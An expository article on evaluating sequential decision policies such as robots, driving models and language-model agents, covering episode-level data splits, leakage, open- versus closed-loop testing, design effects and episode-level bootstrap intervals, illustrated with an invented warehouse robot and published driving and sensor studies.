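# Evaluating sequential decision policies: splitting data by episode and stress testing rare states

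## Policies, episodes and logs

A sequential decision policy is a rule or trained model that picks a series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Examples include the software that steers a self-driving car, a rule that sets a patient's drug doses over a hospital stay, and a language-model agent, a program in which a language model works through a task using tools such as a web browser. Before putting a policy into use, developers usually test it on recorded data or in simulation to predict how it will perform. This is harder than predicting how well a model will label photographs, mostly because a policy's decisions depend on one another.

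### States, actions and rewards

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn behaviour by trial and error. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, divide decision-making into steps. At each step the policy receives the *state*, a description of the current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that measures how well things are going. Steps can vary in length, and actions can range from setting the voltage on a motor to deciding to go to graduate school. A policy is a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of action a in state s.

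One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring one, and on a low battery it can also recharge. Searching finds the most cans, but searching on a low battery may drain it. Somebody then has to rescue the robot, and the penalty is 3 points, compared with the 1 point earned for each can. So whether searching is a good action depends on the battery level, which depends on how much the robot has already searched.

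Strictly, the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Real policies rarely receive the full state. They receive an *observation*, such as a camera image, which leaves out a forklift behind a tall rack even though the forklift is part of the state.

### Episodes and logs

An *episode* is one complete run, such as a drive, a hospital stay, or an agent's attempt at a task. The textbook definition assumes that each episode begins independently of how the last one ended, which isn't always true of real recordings. Some tasks, such as those of a robot that works around the clock, have no natural end, so the tester has to choose where one episode stops and the next begins.

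A *log* is a collection of recorded episodes, and the *behaviour policy* is whatever policy or person chose the actions in it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from health care, where the log consists of real patients' treatment histories and the behaviour policy is their physicians. It would be irresponsible to let a half-trained policy treat patients to collect better data, so the log is fixed and contains only the consequences of the actions the physicians took.

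Language-model agents have the same structure under other names. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls one attempt at a task a "trial" and the full record of that attempt, including every tool call and intermediate result, a "transcript". It also separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

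The format of a log can affect how its steps are grouped into episodes. RLlib, a software library for reinforcement learning, can save a log either as whole episodes or as a table with one row per step. According to the library's documentation, Ray's *Working with offline data*, RLlib reads each table row as a single-step episode because the rows aren't guaranteed to arrive in order and grouped by episode. The table does have a column for the episode's identifier, but a team that drops or ignores it can't tell which steps belong together when dividing the data for testing.

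The later sections all use the same invented example, a warehouse robot that carries goods between shelves and packing stations. Its log has 1,000 episodes of 200 steps each, or 200,000 steps in all, recorded while an older controller drove the robot. A forklift crosses the robot's path in 10 of the episodes. The engineers want to replace the controller with a newly trained policy, and they set aside 200 episodes for testing.

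### Why linked decisions differ from separate predictions

When a model mislabels a photograph, the mistake doesn't affect which photograph comes next. Standard statistical learning assumes that examples are independent and come from the same distribution in training and in use. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the observation that sequential problems violate this assumption, because what the policy observes later depends on what it did earlier.

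Writing out the probability of a whole episode makes the dependence visible. Let d₀ be the distribution of starting states and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The probability of an episode is then

d₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

and so on to the end. The policy π appears at every step. Put a new policy in place of the old one and the warehouse stays the same (d₀ and T don't change), but the states that the robot reaches do.

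The effect can be large. Levine and colleagues describe a result by Ross and colleagues for a policy that learns by copying correct actions. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε on states from the log, and an episode has H steps. The best general upper bound on the expected number of wrong actions per episode grows with H² × ε. If ε is instead the error rate on the states the policy itself reaches, the bound grows only with H × ε. For the warehouse robot, with 200 steps per episode and one error per thousand steps, the bounds are 40 and 0.2 wrong actions per episode, leaving aside a constant in both.

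The factor of 200 between them arises because a single mistake may lead to others. If the robot turns wrongly at step 20, it may enter a part of the warehouse that the old controller never visited. The error rate was measured only on familiar states, so it doesn't limit how many errors the robot could make in the remaining 180 steps. The bound describes the worst case, and a policy that recovers from small errors will do far better.

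Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *LaWanle*, which tested driving models that turn camera images into a planned path. They placed one model, garage, at positions from recorded drives and checked its plans inside road junctions. The point two seconds ahead on the plan lay outside a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path in 2–3% of frames. When garage drove on from states it had reached by itself, the figure was 12%.

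### Training, validation and test sets

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit the policy on the *training set*, then use the *validation set* to compare versions and adjust settings, such as when to stop training. They use the *test set* only to estimate how the finished policy performs on data not used in training or validation. If they repeatedly use the test set to pick the best version, it becomes a second validation set, and the winner's score will tend to be too high because some of its lead is luck.

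To make a test set from the warehouse log, the engineers can draw either 200 episodes or 40,000 of the 200,000 steps at random. Both give a test set of the same size, but drawing single steps puts neighbouring moments of one episode in both the training and test sets, which leaks information about the test set into training. Splitting individual examples at random is usually good enough for photographs of unrelated objects.

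Setting data aside solves only part of the problem, because the 200 test episodes are recordings of the old controller, not the new policy.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop test* scores the actions the policy proposes on recorded states, without carrying them out. The engineers show the new policy each of the 40,000 recorded observations and compare its choice with the old controller's or with a safety rule. The observation at step 51 is the one in the recording, whatever the policy proposes at step 50. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy's actions take effect and determine the states that follow, in a simulator or a real warehouse.

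Open-loop tests take few resources to run, and anyone can repeat them exactly. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving research, acknowledges both advantages but lists what the tests can't measure: errors that build up, interaction with other road users, and recovery from a bad position. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite kind of error, in which an open-loop score penalises a good alternative, and says this happens often. If the old controller stopped for a forklift and the new policy would have taken a side aisle, a comparison with the recording counts the side aisle as a mistake.

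The two kinds of test can give very different results. Gao and colleagues tested driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores a four-second plan from a recorded moment of driving, and they succeeded on 86–95% of the turn samples. Those four models and two others then drove turns in three photorealistic simulators built from real recordings. The six passed 36% of these turns on average, even though the pass rule was more lenient than NAVSIM's. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

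The simulator also matters a good deal, so feedback from the models' own errors doesn't explain all of that gap. One model, WA-JEPA, passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Still, small errors at the junction clearly cause some of the failures. When the researchers rotated the car by 4° at the entry, the three models tested each failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed.

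Closed-loop testing is closer to what users care about. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one closed-loop driving benchmark, calls closed-loop testing the more faithful measure of driving quality, but notes that it has to be done in simulation for safety. Part of the uncertainty then comes from the simulator. If the simulated forklift always brakes for the robot and the real one doesn't, the closed-loop score will be wrong too.

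### Failure rate and deployment distribution

The *deployment distribution* is how often each situation occurs where the policy will be used, including how many forklifts there are, how crowded the aisles get, and how often the floor is wet. The *failure rate* is the probability that an episode drawn from that distribution ends in a defined failure. In the formula above, it is the total probability of all episodes that end that way, with d₀ and T taken from the place of use. The failure rate therefore depends on both the policy and the place, so the same robot can have a different failure rate in another warehouse.

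The results depend on what counts as a "defined failure". Gao and colleagues count five ways to fail a turn, among them leaving the road and stalling, but they don't count crossing a lane marking or running a red light, because they want to isolate turning. A regulator would presumably define failure differently. Anthropic reports a case where the definition was at fault. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's rules that gave the customer a better result. For the warehouse robot, a failure is any collision.

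Small failure rates add up over many episodes. A robot that collides in 1 of every 1,000 episodes on average has a 63% chance of at least one collision in 1,000 independent episodes, and a busy fleet could run that many in a day.

### Three questions behind one score

Suppose the new policy completes 199 of 200 test episodes without a collision in a good closed-loop simulation. Reporting only the 99.5% success rate would obscure at least three different questions.

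*How well does the policy do on new episodes?* Comparing its performance on new episodes with its performance on the training data helps show whether it has memorised particular runs. A test set properly separate from the training set measures performance on new episodes like those in the log.

*How often will it fail in use?* The failure rate depends on the deployment distribution, which may differ from the log, and estimating it takes much more data than people tend to expect. Even if 200 independent episodes produce no collisions, a true failure rate of up to about 1.5% is still consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level.

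*How does the policy behave once a dangerous state has arisen?* A dangerous state is one in which a wrong action can cause serious harm, such as when a forklift crosses the robot's path. The failure rate depends on both how often these states arise and what the policy does in them, so two quite different policies can have the same failure rate. The figures below are again invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
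|---|---|---|
| Collisions in episodes with a forklift crossing | 50% | 5% |
| Collisions in all other episodes | 0.01% | 0.46% |
| Failure rate if 1% of episodes have a crossing | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| Failure rate if 2% of episodes have a crossing | 1.01% | 0.55% |

Each policy would collide about once in 200 ordinary test episodes, so the test could not distinguish them. But policy A hits half the forklifts it encounters, and its failure rate nearly doubles if forklift traffic in the warehouse doubles.

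Published scores similarly hide differences between situations. In HUGSIM, one of the three simulators Gao and colleagues used, garage and WA-JEPA have the same overall score, 0.46, but garage passes 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA passes 68%. The overall score depends mostly on how a model reacts to vehicles that the benchmark inserts into the scene, and little on turns.

The frequency of dangerous states depends on the policy as well as the warehouse. A policy that takes a shortcut through the loading area will meet more forklifts than the old controller did, so the 1% rate in the log may not apply to it. The 200 test episodes also provide very little evidence of how the new policy handles a crossing. A random draw of 200 from the 1,000 episodes contains two of the ten crossings on average, and about one draw in nine contains none.

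## Why an episode should not be divided between training and test

The argument for drawing the warehouse test set as whole episodes, and not as single steps, has three premises:

1. Steps from one episode resemble each other more than steps from different episodes do.
2. A flexible model can exploit this resemblance to get test steps right without learning anything that helps in other episodes.
3. In use, the policy will face new episodes.

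If all of these premises hold, a step-level split gives a score that is too high, because part of the score comes from information the policy won't have in use. This is called *leakage*. The premises hold for most policy logs, but any of them can fail, and in at least one published case the leakage made almost no difference.

### How information crosses the split

Information leaks from training to test most directly through neighbouring steps. Suppose each step independently has a 20% chance of going into the test set. For a test step in the interior of an episode, the probability that the steps just before and after it are both in the test set is 0.2² = 0.04, so the probability that at least one is in the training set is 0.96. That neighbour shows almost the same shelves from almost the same place, and the old controller probably took the same action there, so a model can get the test step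 right by copying that action. On average, 160 of the 200 steps in every episode go into training, so the test contains no unfamiliar episodes.

Many policies receive a window of recent steps instead of a single step, and windows overlap. If each window has L steps and a new one starts every s steps, consecutive windows share a fraction (L − s)/L of their steps, which is 95% for a 20-step window that moves forward one step at a time. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a person walking in an old mine from the magnetic field that a smartphone recorded. Their longest windows held 700 readings, and when a new window started at every reading, consecutive windows shared 99.86% of their readings.

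The researchers then trained 112 model configurations under three different splits. They measured precision, the share of a model's guesses for a location that are correct, averaged over locations. Median precision was 0.992 when they divided windows at random, 0.797 when the test data came from a phone not used in training, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new.

Leakage doesn't explain all of that drop. A new phone or a new walker also makes the task harder, and the study has no split that tests the same people and phones on a new walk. A comparison within the random split gives more specific evidence of leakage. Median precision fell by 0.042 when windows started every 20 readings instead of every 2, which reduces their overlap, and by 0.256 when they started every 100. Some of this loss comes from having fewer windows to train on.

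Even without near-duplicates, leakage occurs if something in the data identifies the episode or the person. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example in which a model has to diagnose Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people always walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. On people it has never seen, the model gets roughly 50% right, because the slow healthy person looks like a patient and the fast patient looks healthy.

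Now suppose the researchers measure each person ten times and divide the 40 records at random. Each person's speed and diagnosis are then in the training set. The model reaches 100% accuracy just by learning which diagnosis goes with each speed, for example that 0.4 metres per second belongs to somebody healthy. This only requires telling four people apart, so the model learns nothing about Parkinson's disease.

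Saeb and colleagues found a similar gap in real smartphone recordings of 30 people doing activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. When they divided the records at random, their model named the wrong activity about 2% of the time, however many people they included. When they kept each person's records together, the error was 27% with one person for training and another for testing, and 7–9% with all 30 people. Unlike a diagnosis, the activity changes within each person's data, so identifying the person wasn't enough to predict the label. The model presumably benefited from training on examples of how that person walks.

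A warehouse episode can be just as recognisable. If a pallet sat in aisle 7 for one morning and the old controller took the long way round, a model trained on some of that episode's steps can match the controller's choices on the others without having learned when a detour makes sense.

Labels can also carry information across an episode. Engineers often label every step according to how the episode ended, for example with a 1 if there was a collision. All 200 steps then have the same label, and a model that recognises the episode from a single training step has the answer for the rest. The problem is milder, but still there, for a model that predicts the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. If G_t is the return at step t and r_t is the reward earned there, then

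G_t = r_t + G_{t+1}.

So the label on a training step differs from the label on the test step just before it by a single reward.

Finally, preprocessing can leak information even when the split is correct. In their tutorial on health records, *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) recommend using only training data to rescale measurements, fill in missing values and select input variables. Computing the average camera brightness from all 1,000 episodes would probably change little. But choosing the best 10 of 500 sensor channels by how well they predict collisions across all 1,000 episodes could bias the test results substantially, because some of the ten will have been chosen for predicting collisions in the test episodes by chance. Filling a gap in a sensor reading with the average of the steps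 before and after it is a different mistake, because it gives the policy information from the future that it can't have in use.

### When the leak matters

A model can benefit from the resemblance between steps in the same episode only if it is flexible enough to tell episodes apart. A hand-written rule such as "stop if anything is within two metres" has no parameters to fit, so its score will vary only by chance however the engineers divide the log.

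The error from dividing episodes also depends on how many there are. Saeb and colleagues simulated between 4 and 32 healthy and ill people, estimated a model's error with both kinds of split, and compared each estimate with the model's error on ten further simulated people. Keeping each person's records together gave an estimate close to the true error, while dividing them between training and test gave one that was far too low. The underestimate was largest with four people and shrank as the number grew, because one person is harder to pick out among many, but it was still present at the largest sizes. The warehouse log's 1,000 episodes should help, but its camera images contain far more identifying detail than the ten numbers per record in the simulation, so it would be risky to assume that the underestimate has disappeared.

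For a leak to distort the result, it must also affect what the test measures. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked for this effect in a simulated navigation task and found almost none. Their controller moves between two rooms using a learned estimate of how many steps separate two states. The estimate is trained on the number of logged steps between two moments of the same episode. When the training data included the episodes that supplied the test's starting points and goals, the controller succeeded in 97.0% of attempts. After the researchers removed all 193 of those episodes from the training data, it succeeded in 96.7%.

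The scoring method probably explains much of this. The controller had to reach the goal in a closed-loop test, so reproducing a recorded label did not improve its score. The two rooms also have the same layout in every episode, so any single episode adds little that the others lack. An open-loop test of the warehouse robot has neither protection, since it compares the policy's choices directly with recorded ones.

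### Whether use brings new episodes

Most of the published disagreement is about the conditions in which the model will be used. The peer review of Saeb and colleagues' paper led to a three-part exchange, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Max Little, one of the reviewers, accepts that models can learn to identify people, but he gives three reasons for doubting that the right solution is to keep all of a person's data in either training or test.

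Similar records needn't depend on each other. If each record comes from picking a person at random and then drawing a measurement typical of that person, one person's records will cluster together, but every record is still an independent draw. A random split then satisfies the usual statistical assumptions. In one clinical data set that Little examined, the correlation between successive records of the same person averaged only 0.06.

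He also objects that keeping all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set makes the two sets come from different distributions. A model that has never seen anyone like the test person may do badly for lack of data, so the higher error could be an artefact of the split.

His remaining objection is that the real fault is a *confound*, a feature that correlates with the label in the data for a reason that won't hold in use. If all the healthy people in a study happen to be younger, a model can diagnose the disease by detecting age, and keeping each person's data entirely in training or entirely in test won't reveal this. Researchers might even trust the result more because they used the approved split.

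Saeb and his co-authors argue that a diagnostic model has to work on new patients, so it should be tested on people who are not in the training data. They write that in a small study with a random split, even the length of people's noses could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease.

Little's point about independence is correct for a fixed group of people. A random split estimates how well the model will do on further records from that group, but not how well it will do on strangers. A clinic would also face the mismatch that Little criticizes in whole-person splits, so the reply seems right on this point. Little's objection about confounds still holds, however. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer in the exchange, agrees that changing the split can measure a confound's effect but can't remove it. If every forklift crossing in the warehouse log happened on the night shift, a policy could learn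 to brake in dim light and still pass a test on whole episodes.

Little also suggests running both kinds of split and comparing the scores. A large difference is a sign that the model may be identifying people or episodes, and engineers can then look for the feature responsible.

In some applications, the model will already have seen data from the person it is used on. A device that tracks one patient's recovery can learn from that patient's past, and both reviewers and authors accept that its test should then use later records from the same patient. The terms "diagnosis" and "prognosis" don't settle which case applies. Saeb and colleagues keep each person's records together for diagnosis, whereas Wilimitis and Walsh suggest that dividing them might suit diagnosis at a single visit and prefer to keep them together for prognosis. It's more useful to ask what will be new when the model is in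 use, which for the warehouse robot is every episode.

### Training on the early part of each episode

Training on the first 160 steps of each episode and testing on the last 40 still puts anything that stays the same throughout the episode in both sets. This split does stop the model from using later steps to fill in earlier ones, and only the first test step in each episode has an immediate neighbour in training.

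Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, compared this compromise with the alternatives for models that separate an image into surface colour and shading. The images came from 23 scenes of an animated film. The score for surface colour is in decibels, and higher is better:

| Split | Score (dB) |
|---|---|
| Frames at random | 17.65 |
| Early frames of each scene for training, late frames for testing | 17.28 |
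| Whole scenes | 16.16 |

The random split scored 1.49 dB above the whole-scene split. Splitting by time removed 0.37 dB of that, or about a quarter. The remaining 1.12 dB makes the squared error look roughly 23% smaller than it is on new scenes. Woo attributes this remaining gap to characters, materials and lighting that persist throughout a scene.

The comparison used image models rather than policies, and only three training runs with one network design, so the size of the effect may differ for a robot. In a separate comparison, however, Woo found that random frames raised the score by 1.6–2.0 dB for each of three designs, which suggests that the effect comes more from the film scenes than from any one network. The explanation also fits the warehouse, where the lighting, the robot's load and the position of the pallet in aisle 7 stay the same for the whole episode.

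Splitting by time also gives a policy an unrepresentative test. The last 40 steps of a delivery consist mostly of approaching a packing station, so the test would hardly cover leaving the shelves or crossing the main aisle. If the score were low, the engineers couldn't tell whether the policy had failed to generalise or whether arrivals are harder.

When a split by time is the right choice, as for the patient with the tracking device, the engineers should leave a gap between the training and test data, because two windows of length L share data unless they start at least L steps apart.

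### Choosing between policies

Inflated scores would be less of a problem if every candidate's score were inflated equally, because the engineers could still pick the best policy even if they overestimated how good it was.

This can fail badly, as it did in the mine study. Platte and colleagues ranked their 112 configurations by score under each split. They set aside 16 whose input was too poor to work under any split. Among the remaining 96, the ranking on random windows had almost no correlation with the ranking on a new phone (−0.05) or a new person (−0.11), though those last two rankings agreed closely with each other (0.82). Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on random windows, those that scored higher there tended to do worse with a new person (−0.65).

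Dividing episodes between training and test can lead a team to choose the wrong inputs. In one of the two mines, adding the phone's tilt and heading to its magnetic readings improved median precision by 0.010 on random windows but reduced it by 0.174 for a new person. The way someone holds a phone may well help identify the walk, though the study didn't test that explanation directly. A team that relied on random windows would have kept the extra inputs. The validation set therefore needs whole episodes too.

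### How to split a log

For the warehouse log, the procedure is as follows.

1. Find where each episode begins and ends, and give every step an episode identifier.
2. Assign whole episodes at random to training, validation and test, and save the list. If several episodes share a patient, a building or a task, the unit to keep whole may have to be larger than an episode.
3. Only then cut the episodes into windows and compute labels such as returns, without letting any window or sum run past the end of an episode.
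4. Fit all preprocessing on the training episodes and apply it unchanged to the others. Conversions that learn nothing from the data, such as changing centimetres to metres, can happen at any point.
5. Check that no episode identifier appears on more than one side.

Finding the boundaries between episodes can be the hardest part. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the published data behind a learned simulator (a *world model*) of a four-legged robot. The file contains ten 20-second episodes joined end to end, but the column that should mark the end of each episode contains only zeros. The accompanying code therefore treated all 9,961 of the file's 40-step windows as valid, although 352 of them start in one episode and finish in the next. Singh found the joins by searching for rows where every joint velocity and action is zero, which the simulator that produced the data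 writes when it resets the robot.

In 32 comparisons, training on the joined windows never measurably worsened the world model's predictions, and in nine it improved them. Singh suggests that the joined windows may have acted as *regularisation*, a mild disturbance that discourages a model from memorising its data. About 3.5% of the windows were joined, the data came from one robot with one gait, and Singh didn't train a policy, so the results could differ on other data. They also concern only training. Missing boundaries matter for testing because a joined window can carry steps from a training episode into the test set, and because nobody can keep episodes whole without knowing where they end.

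The engineers should save a list of which episodes they assigned to training and which to test. In the same release, no file records which rows the published model was trained on, so Singh could not test that model on held-out data and had to train new models to get results on unseen episodes.

A check on identifiers misses copies with different identifiers, such as a drive that somebody uploaded twice. Where data can repeat exactly, the engineers can compare the contents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained models on number sequences in which the previous k values determine the next one. They made sure that no run of k values in a test sequence appeared in any training sequence. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so for the warehouse robot the engineers would have to search for close matches and decide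 how close is too close.

For rare outcomes, Wilimitis and Walsh recommend a *stratified* split, which keeps the share of each outcome equal in the training and test sets. Drawing test episodes separately from those with and without a forklift crossing would guarantee that the test set includes two of the log's ten crossings.

### Counting evidence in episodes

Keeping episodes whole prevents the leak, but the 40,000 steps in the 200 test episodes are still not independent. If glare blinds the camera in one episode, that single cause may lead the policy to make 50 wrong choices in a row.

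Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. Let m be the number of steps per episode and ρ the correlation between the errors at two steps of the same episode. The design effect is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of steps by it gives the number of independent steps that would be equally informative. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and the 40,000 steps are worth about 1,900. If ρ were 0, they would be worth the full 40,000. If ρ were 1, so that each episode was either all right or all wrong, they would be worth 200.

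Suppose the policy takes a wrong action at 5% of the test steps. If we treat the steps as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.2 percentage points. Including the design effect widens it to about ±1 point, so a half-point lead over another policy could easily be luck.

By the same formula, recording more episodes adds more evidence than recording more steps in each one. Doubling the steps in each of the 200 episodes would raise the effective number from about 1,900 to 1,960, and it could not exceed 200/0.1 = 2,000 however many steps were recorded. Recording 100 more episodes would raise it to about 2,900. A collision ends its episode, so each episode can have at most one, and the number of independent observations for collisions is the number of episodes.

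Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much conclusions can depend on this choice. They studied software that detects cars with a laser scanner, and asked whether a limit on false detections that holds in one condition, such as clear weather, also holds in another, such as rain. Each of their 240 tests could show that the limit held, show that it didn't, or be inconclusive. When they counted every frame as independent, 168 tests were conclusive, compared with 5 when they counted each continuous recording once.

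In one of Patel and Jung's data sets, consecutive frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same position. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a safety standard for AI in road vehicles, two such frames are not independent if one is in the training data and the next is in the test data. Patel and Jung also ran a version that split the data by recording but still counted frames. The limits that had failed most consistently failed again, which suggests that the failure verdicts disappeared more because of the change in counting than because of the change in the split.

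Counting each recording as one sample is cautious because it ignores any extra information from the frames within a recording. The design effect would give a figure between the number of recordings and the number of frames, but it requires an estimate of ρ, which Patel and Jung leave to future work. The true number of independent samples can even be smaller than the number of recordings, since some of their recordings come from the same car on the same day.

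### Confidence intervals from whole episodes

Resampling whole episodes gives a confidence interval without an estimate of ρ. The method is a version of the *bootstrap*, which uses repeated draws from the test data to imitate drawing new test sets:

1. Draw 200 episodes from the 200 test episodes with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all the steps of each drawn episode and compute the score.
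3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling keeps all the steps of an episode together, so any similarity between them is preserved. To compare two policies, engineers should compute the difference between their scores on each resampled set, so that both policies face the same mix of easy and hard episodes.

Singh's comparison of two ways of training the world model on the robot data shows why results should be grouped by episode. On 300 short windows, one method predicted the next step better, with a confidence interval for its lead clearly above zero. But that method was ahead in only six of the ten episodes, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.20). For predictions 368 steps ahead, the other method was better in all ten episodes (p = 0.002), which is much stronger evidence of a difference.

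Resampling works poorly with very few units. Singh held out two episodes and took two 400-step stretches from each, which allowed only 4⁴ = 256 possible draws, so the intervals were coarse. Even if one method did better on all four stretches, an exact test could not give a p-value below 1/8. Two stretches from the same episode may also be dependent, so there may be fewer than four independent units. Varoquaux, in the exchange with Little, similarly warns against the medical habit of testing on one person at a time, and recommends test sets of 10–20% of the data. The 200 warehouse episodes are at the upper end of that range.

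The interval covers chance variation in which episodes ended up in the test set, but not in training, because the policy stays fixed throughout. Platte and colleagues retrained identical configurations many times. One configuration had an average precision well above chance, but about one in twenty of its runs scored less than a tenth of the chance level. Engineers who plan to retrain their policy regularly should therefore repeat the training as well as the resampling.

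The bootstrap also gives no useful interval when the test set contains no failures. If none of the 200 episodes ended in a collision, no resampled set will contain one, and the interval will run from 0% to 0%. The engineers then have to use the exact upper limit for 200 independent episodes instead, which is about 1.5%.

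## When separate episodes still share information

Keeping episodes whole stops the steps of one episode from appearing in both training and test. This isn't always enough, because separate episodes often share relevant information. For example, two cars may cross the same junction on different days, or several agents may attempt the same task. If one such episode is in training and another is in test, what the policy learns from the first can help it in the second. A test on unseen episodes may therefore contain little that is new to the policy.

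The *split unit* is whatever the developers keep entirely in either the training set or the test set. It can be a step, an episode, a place, a person or a task. The right choice depends on what will be new when the policy is in use. If the company plans to install the warehouse robot in a second building, the test should use a building that the training data doesn't cover.

### Places that training and test drives share

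NAVSIM, the benchmark of four-second driving plans, uses scenes recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene, so a model has usually trained on the same stretch of road even if it never trained on the test scene itself.

To measure how much this overlap matters, they made a new split that assigns whole regions of each city to training, validation or test. Only 0.2% of test scenes then lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Comparing benchmark scores under the two splits would still be misleading, because the two test sets contain different scenes. Las Vegas, for example, makes up 34% of the original test set and 56% of the geographic one. Ego-MLP, a simple model with no cameras or other outside sensors, even scored 2.3 points higher under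 the geographic split.

The researchers therefore trained each model separately on the two training sets and compared the resulting versions on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which had been used to train them. The original training set often included another drive through the same place, but the geographic one did not.

NAVSIM's score, from 0 to 100, averages progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision, then multiplies the result by penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road. One serious error can therefore reduce a scene's score to zero. The last two columns below split the scenes by whether a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction.

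| Model | Score, original training set | Score, geographic training set | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The three models with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points, and Ego-MLP lost 1.5. Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion and can't recognise a place, so its loss is a rough estimate of the effect of the other differences between the training sets.

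Nearly all of the original training set's advantage comes from the 6,769 scenes where a training drive had passed. If that set simply produced better driving models, the advantage would appear everywhere. For the models with sensors, the advantage is largest within 2 metres of a training drive, and beyond 5 metres it is indistinguishable from zero. On the 1,172 remaining scenes, Latent TransFuser did better with the geographic training set. That result depends on about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, the only one of the four cities with left-hand traffic. The geographic training set has about 50% more Singapore scenes, which may explain this result, though a direct test was inconclusive.

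Latent TransFuser draws a map of its surroundings as well as planning a path, and the map gives further evidence of what the models had learned. About 65% of the map covers ground hidden from the car's sensors. The researchers scored the map by dividing the area that both it and the true map mark as road by the area that either marks as road. With the original training set, the score was 0.63 on visible ground and 0.59 on hidden ground. With the geographic training set, it was 0.54 on visible ground and 0.40 on hidden ground. Since the model receives only the current camera images, it must have learned the hidden roads largely from training drives.

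Removing the map-drawing task from training barely changed DiffusionDrive's loss and increased Latent TransFuser's, so a model can memorise places without being trained to draw maps of them.

The original training set gave DiffusionDrive an advantage of about 7 points on scenes that only that set contained, and 6.9 points on new scenes at places that set covered. Keeping the test scene out of training therefore removed hardly any of the advantage when the training set still included other scenes from the same place.

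The inflated scores distorted the gaps between the models but, unlike in the mine study, didn't change their order. On the shared scenes, DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive was 5.7 points with the original training set and 8.3 with the geographic one. DiffusionDrive's lead over Latent TransFuser shrank from 6.4 to 4.2. The figures for DrivoR and Ego-MLP are less certain because the researchers trained those models only once on each training set, compared with three times for the other two.

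Researchers had found the same problem earlier in *online mapping*, in which a model draws the road around a car from its current sensor readings. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two of the most used datasets in this field. About 85% of test samples in nuScenes and 42% in Argoverse 2 were within 5 metres of a training sample. Dividing the data by place lowered some methods' scores by more than 45 points on a 100-point scale of mapping accuracy. It also changed some beliefs about which designs work best. For example, extra training on depth seemed to help less than people had thought.

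Whether a split is sound depends on what is being tested. The original splits divided the recordings by time, which easily prevents the same vehicle from appearing in the same position in both training and test data. This suited their first purpose, testing how well a model detects vehicles. But the splits caused leakage when researchers reused the data to test maps, because roads stay where they are.

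Poor maps can also affect driving. SparseDrive, a model that draws a map and plans a path, had an average collision rate of 0.08% on nuScenes with the original split. Poh and colleagues measured 0.79% with the geographic split. The two splits use different test scenes, so harder scenes may account for some of the increase.

### Why another study found no effect

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, came to the opposite conclusion. They removed every Pittsburgh scene from DrivoR's training data and tested the model only in Pittsburgh, using a newer version of the benchmark, NAVSIMv2. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, whereas it should have fallen if DrivoR had relied on memorising Pittsburgh.

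They repeated the test on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in simulated towns. Removing two towns from training barely changed the driving score in those towns, from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorising places is unlikely to be the main reason for the model's performance.

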